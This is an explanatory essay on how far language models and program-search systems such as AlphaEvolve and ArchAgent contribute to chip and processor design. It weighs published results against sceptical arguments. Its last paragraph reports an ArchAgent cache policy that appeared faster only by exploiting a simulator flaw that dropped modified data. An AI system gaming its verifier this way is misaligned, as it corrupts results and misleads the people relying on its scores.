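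Architect Labs also has a commercial reason to emphasise how little people contributed. It raised $24 million in June 2026 to make custom chips cheaper and faster to design, according to Reuters' *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell* (2026). Krishna and colleagues found that their models were weak at the kind of architectural decisions that a good specification can settle in advance. So the two architects may have done the work that software skill helps with least.

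### OpenAI's test on two open processors

Verkor and Architect Labs each demonstrated a system on a few designs. In November 2026, OpenAI published a test that compares five of its models on the same tasks. The test uses two open-source RISC-V processors: PicoRV32, a compact core for FPGAs, and Ibex, the embedded processor in the OpenTitan security chip.

In the first task, each model received a processor's existing code and had to increase its *throughput*, the number of instructions it completes per second:

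$$\text{throughput} = \text{instructions per tick} \times \text{ticks per second}$$

The two factors often conflict. For example, a hypothetical core that completes 0.25 instructions per tick at 400 MHz has a throughput of 100 million instructions per second. A redesign might complete 0.5 per tick but slow the clock to 300 MHz because each tick has to fit in more logic. Throughput would rise to 150 million, so the change would be worth making. If the clock slowed to 180 MHz instead, throughput would fall to 90 million and the change wouldn't be worth making.

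ITHome, a Chinese technology site, gives the fullest account of the scoring. A simulation first checked that the new processor worked. The researchers then measured how many instructions it completed per clock cycle on programs the model hadn't seen, so that the model couldn't tailor the processor to them. Yosys, an open-source synthesis program, estimated its highest clock speed. A design scored zero if it failed the correctness check or took up more than 16 times the original area. The best designs under the test's limits scored 1.0, according to Tom's Hardware.

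The second task asked the models to design a core from a written specification and a code template. They could choose how data should move and how many pipeline stages to use. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs across both tasks, both processors and several token budgets.

Newer models did better. With about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors. When improving the existing PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on a similar budget. Both models can already write excellent software, so that gap suggests that AI skill at circuit design was still improving quickly.

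The cause of the improvement is less clear. It could come from better general reasoning, but OpenAI has also been working on chip design directly. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer, AI for Chip Design* describes a team that combines model training with hardware expertise, and Infobae reports that some of the models used late in the Jalapeño project specialised in chip design. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI is licensing Synopsys's tools to develop that model. The trend across generations therefore can't show how much of the progress in circuit design came from skill at software.

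The rules also allow designs to gain speed by using much more area. The limit of 16 times the original area is very generous, especially for PicoRV32, which is meant to be small. An engineer could speed up such a core by adding a deeper pipeline or a faster multiplier, but many buyers of a small processor would reject the larger result. Improving a commercial design by a few per cent after experts have already optimised it for speed, power and area together is a different task, and probably a harder one.

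At a budget of about 112,000 tokens, all five models scored higher when designing from the specification than when improving the existing code. Designing from scratch has advantages, because a pipeline is easier to plan from the start than to fit into a finished processor. But OpenAI cautions that the new designs could leave out features of the originals, such as performance counters and extra instructions, that did little for throughput in this test. Software rewrites often look faster than the original for the same reason. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* notes that these designs weren't always functionally complete and hadn't undergone comprehensive physical verification.

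OpenAI says the test would be closer to production work if it required the models to keep every feature, limited area more tightly and checked timing after physical synthesis. The timing check matters most for the question of transfer, because Krishna and colleagues found that programmers' habits misled their models on physical timing.

### How the sceptical case has held up

*Revolution or Hype?* appeared in 2025, before any of these systems. Xu and five colleagues wrote it for a panel at a chip-design conference. Wang thought language models could eventually help automate the whole design process, while Markov, also a leading critic of AlphaChip, doubted that they would replace the core algorithms of EDA. The paper still sets out the sceptical case well, though later results have weakened some parts of it more than others.

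The sceptics' argument that training data is too scarce looks weakest. Xu and colleagues called the shortage "a major showstopper", but models have since produced working processors and accelerators. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs problems and a verifier more than it needs finished designs to imitate, and simulators can check the designs a model produces. Another is that AI developers can partner with companies that have what they lack. If OpenAI's progress depends on such partnerships, the sceptics were right that public data wasn't enough and only overestimated how hard the shortage would be to overcome.

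Qiang Xu, the lead author, also argued that models trained on text can't fully capture how a small change to a circuit affects its speed and power. He proposed *large circuit models*, which would learn from a circuit's connections and physical layout as well as its code. In his view, language models should interpret what an engineer wants, and circuit models should work out how to build it. OpenAI's models reportedly achieved gains on AMD's processors by rewriting RTL as text, which counts against that division of labour, but a model trained on circuits might still do better.

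Markov's argument about numbers has held up well. He pointed out that placement and timing analysis require an enormous amount of precise calculation, which language models do inefficiently, and he expected conventional algorithms to keep their advantage there. Conventional software still does these calculations in all the later work for which the tools are known. Design Conductor used free layout software and read its timing reports, and OpenAI used Yosys and Synopsys tools. Markov had also called models that use specialised tools a promising direction, so their success is closer to what he expected than the paper's title might suggest.

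The panel's concerns about correctness are still unresolved. Rolf Drechsler, a specialist in verification, warned that even an error rate of 0.1 per cent could be catastrophic in safety-critical chips, and wanted formal methods to check a model's output. Leon Stok of IBM made a similar point about the final checks before manufacture, when a design with billions of transistors has to be completely right. Simulation can find errors only in the situations it covers, while a formal proof can cover every situation within its assumptions. It is encouraging that Redwood's system produced formal proofs as well as a design, but when the same system writes both, someone still has to check that it proved the right properties.

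Markov also asked developers to describe their training data and let third parties run the evaluations. Verkor, Architect Labs and OpenAI all tested their own systems. An outside team could learn a good deal by asking several models to design an unpublished circuit with every feature in the specification, then checking the finished layouts.

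## What language models contributed to manufactured chips

Language models have also changed circuits that companies went on to manufacture. OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for *inference* (running trained models for users), contains arithmetic circuits that the company's models redesigned. TSMC manufactures it on a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. AMD has sent a design with model-written changes for manufacture. But experienced engineers worked on both projects, so a working chip alone doesn't show how much the models contributed.

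### Who did what on Jalapeño

OpenAI's engineers chose the chip's architecture. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes 64 core slices, each with its own slice of memory, so that data stays close to the circuits that use it. A fast network moves numbers between the cores during a calculation, and a slower one handles everything else. The engineers chose not to stack chips in layers or build optical links into the package, decisions that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, described to Tom's Hardware as "pragmatic trade-offs". OpenAI credits its models with implementing and improving parts of this design, but not with choosing it.

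Infobae reports that Broadcom worked mainly on the physical design and manufacturing. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) adds that Broadcom brought expertise in connectivity. The chip reuses some existing interface circuits, but OpenAI wrote most of the RTL from scratch. Its design team averaged fewer than 100 people, apparently not counting Broadcom's staff.

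The models contributed most between these two stages, when the team turned the architecture into code. Engineers wrote more than half of the core in XLS's software-like language. Chris Leary of OpenAI, quoted in Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años*, said that AI was much better at work that looked like software. AI contributed much less to the physical design, which still depended largely on Broadcom and human engineers.

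According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, Ho described a more ambitious approach at a Synopsys event, saying that his team's engineers start hundreds of agents to work on verification, area and *timing closure* (repeatedly adjusting a design until every signal arrives on time). The team's models improved a great deal during the project, so he may have been describing newer methods than those used for most of Jalapeño.

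Leary's remark is some of the best evidence that skill at software helped, though the choice of XLS had made the transfer easier.

### A smaller multiplier that finishes sooner

OpenAI's most detailed example is a multiplier in the matrix unit, the part of the chip that multiplies large tables of numbers. The redesigned multiplier used about 15 per cent less *cell area*, the combined area of its logic gates and registers, and produced its answer in one clock cycle instead of two.

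A multiplier works much like long multiplication on paper. In binary, 5 × 6 is 101 × 110. The circuit makes a row for each digit of the second number (0, 1010 and 10100) and adds the rows to get 11110, which is 30. Making the rows is easy because every digit is 0 or 1. Adding them takes longer, since a carry in one column can change the next. Multipliers in AI chips usually handle *floating-point* numbers, such as $1.5 \times 2^4$, so they also have to add the exponents and round the result.

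A two-cycle multiplier is typically pipelined, with registers in the middle that hold the intermediate result until the next clock cycle. Removing them saves area, but the whole calculation then has to fit into one cycle, which lasts about 0.59 nanoseconds at Jalapeño's clock speed of 1.70 GHz.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first half of the calculation takes 0.35 nanoseconds and the second takes 0.30. Each half fits into a tick, but together they take 0.65 nanoseconds, which is about 0.06 nanoseconds longer than a tick. If an engineer only deleted the registers, the multiplier would give wrong answers at full speed. The engineer would also have to make the logic faster, which usually requires more gates or larger ones, so a redesign that met the deadline and still saved area would be a real achievement.

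But if each half had taken only 0.25 nanoseconds, the registers would have been unnecessary, and removing them would have been a much easier improvement. OpenAI hasn't published the two circuits, so outsiders can't tell how difficult the change was.

Getting each answer a tick earlier doesn't necessarily mean more answers per second, because a pipelined multiplier can start a new calculation on every tick while it finishes the previous one. It does shorten the wait when the next step depends on the result. The surrounding circuit also has to change to handle the earlier answer.

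The models also reduced an adder's cell area by about 15 per cent without changing its two-cycle delay. In the vector unit, which applies the same operation to many numbers at once, they found ways to share hardware between calculations and store fewer intermediate results.

These are familiar ways to optimise a circuit. Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said experts had confirmed the area savings were possible but would have needed about a month to find them by hand. On that account, the models' contribution was mostly speed. That could matter a good deal in a short project, because designers can't add an area saving to a version of the chip after its tape-out.

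### The August and November figures

OpenAI presented area savings at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 and published them again in November. Some of the figures changed.

| Circuit | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix unit | 10% less area | About 10% less standard-cell area |
| Vector unit ("SIMD unit" in August) | 8% less area | About 13% less standard-cell area |
| Multiplier | 56% improvement, for the BF16 number format | About 15% less cell area, and one cycle instead of two |
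| Adder | 10% improvement, for an FP32 accumulator | About 15% less cell area, still two cycles |
| Dot-product circuit | 21% improvement, for the FP4 number format | Further savings, with no figure |

OpenAI hasn't explained the differences. For the vector unit, the two figures may measure different things. The November figure covers only standard cells, while the August figure may have covered the whole unit, including any memory blocks that the models didn't change. If standard cells made up about 62 per cent of the unit, a 13 per cent saving in cells would be an 8 per cent saving overall. The matrix unit's figure could be the same both times because the unit consists almost entirely of arithmetic logic. OpenAI may also have revised its estimate.

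The two multiplier figures may be closer than they look if they refer to the same circuit. Cutting the area by 15 per cent and halving the delay would reduce the product of area and delay by a little over 57 per cent, close to the 56 per cent reported in August. But this is a guess, because Tom's Hardware doesn't state what the 56 per cent measured.

OpenAI made the measurements itself in both months. The August comparison was with human "baseline" designs, and a circuit written by a new team in a hurry probably had more room for improvement than one refined over several generations. OpenAI also described the changes as "silicon proven". Tests on the manufactured chip can show that a redesigned circuit works, but they can't directly confirm that it is 13 per cent smaller than the human version unless somebody manufactures that version too, and OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

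### From one unit to the whole chip

Hardwareluxx points out that the savings apply to individual logic blocks and not to the area of the chip. The saving for the whole chip depends on how much of it the unit occupies:

$$\text{chip saving} = \text{unit's share of chip area} \times \text{saving within the unit}$$

OpenAI hasn't published how much of the chip's area the matrix and vector units occupy. If the matrix units took up 20 per cent, a 10 per cent saving in their area would free 2 per cent of the chip. If the vector units took up another 5 per cent, a 13 per cent saving there would add about 0.65 per cent, for a total of roughly 2.7 per cent. If the matrix units took up 40 per cent instead, their contribution would double to 4 per cent.

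Even this calculation is generous, because it treats each unit as if it contained only standard cells. Smaller cells also don't automatically make a smaller chip, because layout tools leave some space between cells for wires, and the size of a block may depend on its memory or connections.

A small saving can still be useful if it lets engineers include something they would otherwise leave out. OpenAI reported at Hot Chips that AI optimisation had made room for circuitry that wouldn't otherwise have fitted into its assigned block, though it didn't name the circuitry. The same savings may also be repeated across the 64 slices, but the formula already counts all 64, so multiplying by 64 again would overcount them.

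### What the nine months measure

In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) called Jalapeño's nine-month development what it believed to be the fastest ever for a high-performance custom chip. One line describes this as going from "design to production", but tape-out comes before production. The team began writing RTL in February 2025 and taped out the design in November. The first chips arrived in May 2026, 15 months after the first RTL, and OpenAI planned to start deploying them by the end of the year. (Tom's Hardware quotes Ho as dating the start of the AI-assisted work to November 2025, but that was the month of tape-out.)

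Work on the architecture started earlier. Infobae and Xataka both report that the project took less than 20 months from initial architecture to first silicon. The project therefore started no earlier than about September 2024, so architecture to tape-out took at most about 14 months.

Ho compares nine months with an old norm of 18 months to two years, but the size of the improvement depends on when companies usually start counting. If they count from the first RTL, OpenAI at least halved the time. If they count from the start of architecture work, the comparable figure for Jalapeño could be as high as 14 months, which would be a much smaller improvement.

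OpenAI has also revised the chip, and the new version reportedly delivers up to 25 per cent more performance per watt. Tom's Hardware considers that gain closer to what a new generation would bring than an ordinary revision. It suggests that the first design may have contained mistakes, by people or models. A fast tape-out is less valuable if engineers have to fix the chip afterwards, though new teams often need a revision even on slower schedules.

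No one can say how much time the models saved, because no second team designed Jalapeño without them. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, takes the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but it also cites heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very good team. Broadcom's experience and the decision to avoid the riskiest packaging technologies must have helped too. Ho expects later projects to go faster than they would without AI, but he wouldn't promise another nine-month schedule.

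### Programs for the finished chip

Once the chips arrived, OpenAI needed *kernels* for them, which are low-level programs that each run one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Writing a good kernel means deciding where to put each piece of data, when to move it, and how to keep the arithmetic circuits busy while the data is moving.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares some model-written kernels with kernels written by human experts for selected parts of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's publicly downloadable language model. The model-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster. OpenAI notes that these figures don't apply to GPT-OSS as a whole. If the selected parts took up half the running time, for example, making them 1.6 times faster would make GPT-OSS only about 1.23 times faster overall.

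Human experts are a reasonable baseline, but OpenAI doesn't report how long they had worked on their kernels. The experts were also writing for a new chip, and their first working versions may have left easy gains for anyone who spent more time on them.

Infobae reports a larger improvement on a kernel for *attention*, the operation that lets a language model use earlier parts of a text. In about 40 hours, the kernel's performance rose from 0.31 per cent of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94 per cent. The 287-fold speedup means little, because the starting version barely used the chip. The final figure is more informative, since it shows that little room for improvement remains.

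Kernels are software, so this work is much closer to the models' usual training than circuit design is. It still required some transfer to an unfamiliar machine, because nobody outside OpenAI had written programs for Jalapeño and the public web had no Jalapeño kernels to copy. The team used OpenAI's Codex programming tool with GPT-Astra, and within two months it had three downloadable models running well, none of which were in the original production plan.

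The task was easier than programming in the esoteric languages that earlier models had failed at. Jalapeño's programming environment belongs to the open-source Triton ecosystem, which programmers already use for other accelerators, and OpenAI designed the chip to behave predictably so that AI could program it. The models could also measure each kernel's speed and try again. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had trained the models on Jalapeño kernels beforehand, which would have been fairly easy with this feedback.

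The finished system's performance is weaker evidence of what the models contributed. On InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, OpenAI measured Jalapeño doing 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as comparable Nvidia systems at peak throughput, based on each chip's rated power. That result reflects the chip's architecture, memory, manufacturing process and software together, so it doesn't show how much the models helped.

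### AMD's processors

AMD's designs are a harder baseline because its engineers had already optimised them heavily, so any improvement can't be explained only by a new team having rushed the original work. OpenAI reports that its model improved power, performance and area (PPA) by up to 14 per cent on parts of AMD's flagship graphics processor, and by single-digit percentages in key blocks of its next flagship central processor.

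The 14 per cent is hard to interpret, because "up to" refers to the best result and OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown. Companies can also combine the three parts of PPA in different ways. Suppose that the measure is speed divided by the product of power and area. A block that became 5 per cent faster while using 5 per cent less power and 3 per cent less area would then improve by about 14 per cent:

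$$\frac{1.05}{0.95 \times 0.97} \approx 1.14$$

A 14 per cent improvement could also mean a smaller block with the same speed and power. In either case, the whole graphics processor wouldn't become 14 per cent faster. As with Jalapeño, the effect depends on how much of the chip the improved blocks occupy. OpenAI hasn't named the blocks or, as Hardwareluxx notes, the chip generations.

OpenAI's claim that the work achieved roughly a year of progress in less than five months has the same problem. It presumably compares the gains with AMD's usual rate of improvement, and outsiders can't check it without knowing that rate.

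OpenAI states that AMD verified the gains in its own central processor. OpenAI doesn't say explicitly who calculated the 14 per cent, although its model used Synopsys tools to estimate the effects of its changes. Under the companies' 2025 partnership, OpenAI received a warrant to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares (OpenAI, 2025). It gains that right in stages as it deploys AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. Both companies therefore benefit from good news about AMD's products, so AMD's verification isn't disinterested.

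AMD also has a strong reason to check the circuits, since a faulty one could ruin an expensive chip. It put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture and others into the files for future versions. That decision is better evidence than the percentages, because it shows AMD considers at least some of the changes worth using. The Jalapeño circuits have passed a further test, since OpenAI has already run them in finished chips.

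### General skill and specialised training

The early work on Jalapeño is the best case for separating general skill from specialised training. OpenAI says its engineers began in early 2025 with o3-mini, a reasoning model, and that "even that early model" found worthwhile improvements. Accounts differ on the model. Hardwareluxx and ITHome's *OpenAI 发布芯片设计最新成果*, reporting on the same post, name GPT-4o, while Infobae names o3. All three were publicly available general models. If engineers used one of them without further training, it could probably apply what it had learned from code, mathematics and general reading to circuits.

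Later gains are harder to attribute. By the end of the project, the team was also using its specialised chip-design models, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed which model did which task. The first version's circuits were fixed at tape-out, so models that became available after that can't have contributed to them. But OpenAI could have switched from general models to specialised ones at any point in the nine months before tape-out. The AMD results are no easier to attribute, since OpenAI hasn't described how the model involved was trained.

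OpenAI and Synopsys are training a model called GPT-Synopsys to use chip-design tools, which suggests that they see limits to what general skill can do. According to Asianet Newsable, they want to widen the range of design tasks that models can handle and improve how OpenAI evaluates the models against trusted engineering tools. Infobae reports that even the precursors of GPT-6 Astra that the Jalapeño team used late in the project could write Verilog directly but were only close to operating some of the design tools by themselves.

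General models may lack only fairly shallow knowledge, such as each tool's commands and conventions. If a general model performs nearly as well as GPT-Synopsys once it has the manuals and some practice, GPT-Synopsys will mainly save customers the trouble of teaching a general model. The gap would be deeper if the model also had to learn how a change in code affects the physical circuit. Verkor's models had trouble with this and corrected their mistakes only after repeated timing reports.

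The companies also have commercial reasons to build a specialised model. Synopsys can offer customers an AI that works with its own products, and OpenAI gets access to tools whose results chip designers already trust. So the project is only moderate evidence that general models aren't good enough.

Such comparisons may soon become harder to make. Ho says that OpenAI wants to use what it learned from Jalapeño to improve its commercial models. If it does, future general models will already have learned from circuit design work, so good circuits from them will be weaker evidence of how far software skill transfers to chip design.

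## Automated program search in algorithms and processor design

Google has used one system, AlphaEvolve, to improve mathematical constructions, data-centre software, kernels and a chip circuit. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a program, tests the results and builds on the ones that work. It is a useful example of method transfer because the procedure stays the same across problems. AlphaEvolve doesn't train the language model on each new problem, so anything learned about scheduling stays in a database of scheduling programs and can't help with circuits.

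### How the search works

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a program that already runs, marks the parts it may change and writes a verifier that scores any version of the program. The program can be crude to begin with. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues set out in *AlphaEvolve* (2025):

1. Pick a program from the database, plus a few other good ones for inspiration.
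2. Show them to a language model with their scores and ask for an improvement.
3. Apply the model's edits to make a new program.
4. Run the verifier on the new program.
5. Store the new program and its scores in the database.

The search can work even when many of the model's ideas are bad, because the verifier rejects them. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, since a search that only edits the current best program can get stuck on an approach that can't be improved further. To save time, the verifier can start with easy tests and drop any program that does badly on them.

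AlphaEvolve had two main predecessors at DeepMind. AlphaTensor (2022) used reinforcement learning to search for faster ways to multiply matrices and was built only for that problem. FunSearch (2023) combined a language model with evolutionary search but could change only one short Python function. It needed millions of proposals, so its verifier had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can edit files of several hundred lines in any programming language. It typically needs only thousands of proposals, which leaves time for verifiers that run for hours on many machines. It also gets better results from stronger language models, whereas FunSearch didn't benefit from larger ones.

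### One procedure on five problems

The table lists five problems from Novikov and colleagues' paper. For each one, Google changed the program, the verifier and the background information in the prompt.

| Problem | Program to improve | What the verifier measured | Baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | A standard search algorithm | Multiplications needed by the methods it finds | 49 | 48 |
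| Data-centre scheduling | Google's existing rule | Wasted capacity in a simulated data centre | The existing rule | 0.7% of all computing resources recovered |
| Matrix kernel for training Gemini | A rule for splitting up matrices | Running time on real TPUs | Experts' rule | 23% faster on average |
| Attention kernel for graphics processors | Code generated by a compiler | Running time, with checks on the output | The unmodified code | 32% faster |
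| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Verilog that engineers had already optimised | Area and power, with checks on behaviour | The existing circuit | Unneeded bits removed, no figure |

Matrix multiplication is the easiest result for outsiders to check, because Google published the new methods. The standard way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications. AlphaTensor later reduced this to 47, but only for arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which include the real numbers.

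Saving one multiplication matters more for large matrices, because the method can be applied to blocks within blocks. A 64 × 64 matrix has three such levels, so the number of multiplications falls from 49³ (117,649) to 48³ (110,592), or by 6 per cent. Real programs don't become 6 per cent faster, because multiplying complex numbers takes more work than multiplying ordinary ones, and a computer also has to do additions and move data.

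The scheduling result is a short formula. Each job needs processors and memory, and a machine that has run out of one can't make use of what it has left of the other. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processors that a job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule scores the machine as

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 GB of memory. On a machine with 8 processors and 16 GB free, $c$ and $m$ are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 5 processors and 80 GB free, $c$ is 0.8, $m$ is 0.1 and the score is about −9. The rule avoids the second machine, where the job would leave 72 GB of memory with only one processor to use it.

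Google tested this rule on recent data not used in the search, then introduced it across its data centres and measured the gain there. In a fleet of a million machines, recovering 0.7 per cent of capacity would be like adding 7,000 machines.

The kernel result also comes from a fair test, because Google collected the matrix sizes its engineers use, guided the search with half of them and tested the new rule on the rest. The faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent, which implies that this kernel had taken up only about 5 per cent of that time.

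The circuit result is the weakest of the five. AlphaEvolve found some bits the circuit didn't need, and Google's chip designers confirmed that removing them was safe. But synthesis software found the same saving independently, so the edit may have made no difference to the finished chip.

### Later claims from Google

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May update from the AlphaEvolve team, describes the system as a regular tool in TPU design. In it, Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, mentions a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. Novikov and colleagues had called their circuit edit simple, so Dean may mean a later circuit. The update gives no figures for the circuit Dean mentions.

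It does give figures for other fields. AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. A neural network for planning power flow in electricity grids found workable solutions 14 per cent of the time before AlphaEvolve's changes and over 88 per cent afterwards. AlphaEvolve also cut the extra data written for each request in Google's Spanner database by 20 per cent. FM Logistic, a customer, reports routes that are 10.4 per cent more efficient. AlphaEvolve has been on general sale since July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*.

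These examples span biology, energy and transport, but in all of them AlphaEvolve improved software that a computer could score. Google DeepMind chose them as its most significant successes and doesn't report how often the system failed. They are good evidence that the method works in many industries, but they don't show what share of each industry's problems it can handle.

### Deciding what a processor keeps in fast memory

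ArchAgent, a more detailed test in hardware, uses AlphaEvolve to design parts of a processor. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) report both the results and what went wrong. The team comes from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, so the work isn't independent of AlphaEvolve's developer.

A processor has small, fast memories called *caches*, which hold copies of data that it may need again. When a cache is full, a *replacement policy* determines which item to remove. A common policy, LRU, removes the item that has gone unused for longest. This usually works but can fail badly. Suppose a cache has room for two items and a program reads A, B and C in a repeating cycle. LRU always removes the item that the program will read next, so the cache never helps. A policy that kept A would serve a third of the requests from the cache.

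Computer architects have held competitions for better policies, with a fixed storage limit and a shared simulator, ChampSim. ArchAgent treats the policy as the program to improve and ChampSim as the verifier. The score is the number of instructions the processor completes per clock cycle, compared with the number it completes under LRU.

Gupta and colleagues tried two sets of workloads. On SPEC 2006, which researchers have studied heavily, ArchAgent took 18 days to find a policy 0.9 per cent faster than Mockingjay, the previous best. One of its ideas was a tiny counter for each item that records how often the processor has used it, up to three times, and makes well-used items harder to remove. On a set of Google's data-centre workloads, ArchAgent needed only two days to beat the previous best policy by 5.3 per cent. (This is the difference between two gains over LRU, 8.2 and 2.9 per cent.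 Compared directly with the earlier policy, the gain is about 5.2 per cent.)

The larger gain was probably easier to get. Mockingjay, designed for SPEC-like programs, ran the Google workloads 9.5 per cent slower than plain LRU. The best earlier policy on them was SHiP, an older one that nobody had tailored to data centres. SHiP learns whether an item was worth keeping only when the item leaves the cache. ArchAgent's policy learns each time the processor asks for data, so it adapts sooner. This is a sensible improvement, but a human expert who had worked on these workloads might also have found it.

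Both final tests also used the same programs as the searches, but ran them for longer. The results therefore show that ArchAgent can tailor a policy to known workloads, but not how the policy would perform on others. Tailoring may be enough for a company that knows what its machines will run.

Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent worked three to five times faster than the people who developed the earlier policies, based on those people's recollections of how long they took. ArchAgent also had a head start in this comparison because its search began from Mockingjay's code. The two-day search ran without human intervention, but people prepared it and checked its results. "There is still a lot of human guidance," Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*.

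### A harder problem for the same method

The team next worked on *prefetching*, in which a processor guesses what data it will need and fetches it early. The problem is harder because modern processors prefetch at three levels of cache, and a change that helps at one level can cancel a gain at another. Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *ArchAgent v2* that the original ArchAgent made little progress on prefetching.

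Splitting up the problem made the method work. The new version improved the prefetcher closest to the processor first, froze it, moved to the next level, and adjusted all three prefetchers together at the end. That order followed what had worked for people in a 2026 prefetching competition. After two months, the result was 0.3 per cent faster than BertiGO, the competition's winner, on a test that included workloads the search hadn't seen.

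The results behind this small overall lead are mixed. With one processor core and limited memory bandwidth, the new design gained 4.6 per cent over the competition's baseline, while BertiGO gained 2.6 per cent. With several cores, the new design was about 1.5 per cent slower than BertiGO. Simulating several cores takes so long that the team left it until the last stage of the search. Gonzalez and colleagues say the design has limited novelty and mostly combines known ideas well.

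Prefetching and cache replacement are closely related parts of the same memory system, and both searches used the same simulator. If the method needed this much adjustment to move between them, it may need much more in a field its developers know less well.

### Whether the evolution matters

Other teams have built open versions of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The method therefore works outside Google, at least for problems that anyone can score, but nobody else can repeat the scheduling or TPU work without Google's data and designs.

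It is less clear that the evolutionary part is necessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The other asks for a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran, regardless of score, and asks for another batch. Both methods and ShinkaEvolve used Gemini 2.5 models, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method.

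The first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second did so on six. The first also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on two problems and the second on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may have played a part. But on a separate set of ten optimisation problems, each of the simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

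How people set up a problem sometimes mattered more than how the computer searched. One of the nine problems is to find the lowest possible value of a bound in Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in Gideoni and colleagues' test also reached 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

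The main exception is the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. The simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve did worse on this problem and on matrix multiplication when Novikov and colleagues switched off evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time. Building on earlier attempts probably helps when a good answer takes many small steps to reach. But ShinkaEvolve uses evolution too and did worst, so AlphaEvolve's budget or the advice it received must also have mattered.

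If simple sampling does nearly as well as evolutionary search on many problems, AlphaEvolve's range owes less to that search and more to the language model and the people who set up the problems. Language models are pretrained on text about scheduling, geometry and Verilog. AlphaEvolve's range may therefore come partly from what its model learned about each field, and not only from a search method that transfers between them.

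### When the method carries over

Novikov and colleagues restrict AlphaEvolve to problems that a computer can score, which excludes those that need manual experiments. The ArchAgent work suggests a fuller condition. Program search should transfer to a new field if answers can be written as programs and scored quickly, with few resources, and in a way that is hard to cheat. The method is likely to fail on problems that don't meet all of these requirements.

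Program search needs an answer that can be written as a program. That includes more than software, because a program can also output a circuit or the positions of 593 spheres, but it excludes hands-on skill. For example, if a laboratory wants its technicians to damage fewer cells when moving them between dishes, a program could print better instructions. But much of a good technician's skill isn't in any instructions, and a computer can't do the technician's work to test the result.

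Manufacturing every candidate chip to score it would cost too much. The first of several searches in ArchAgent v2 tried more than 12,000 designs, and even at $10 million per tape-out, making them all would cost more than $120 billion. Chip designers have to score designs in a simulator instead, so the simulator's accuracy limits how good the search results can be.

Speed is a separate requirement, because spending more doesn't always make a search faster. A company searching for a program to control farm irrigation could test a thousand versions at once on a thousand plots, but if each round of ideas depends on the last harvest, ten rounds take ten years. Processor simulation is a milder case. Gupta and colleagues found that some full multi-core tests took two to four days, so they scored candidates on much shorter runs. Some policies that did well on the short runs did worse on the long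 ones.

Cheating is the hardest problem to foresee. One of ArchAgent's early policies seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3 to 4 per cent, but it did so by exploiting a flaw in ChampSim. Data that the processor has changed must be saved somewhere. The policy kept some of this data out of the cache, which ChampSim doesn't support, and the simulator lost it. The simulated processor sped up because it skipped the work of saving the data, but a real one would have corrupted its data. ChampSim had a check for this mistake, but the simulator was so slow that the researchers had compiled it with speed optimisations, which removed the check and made ChampSim easier to cheat.

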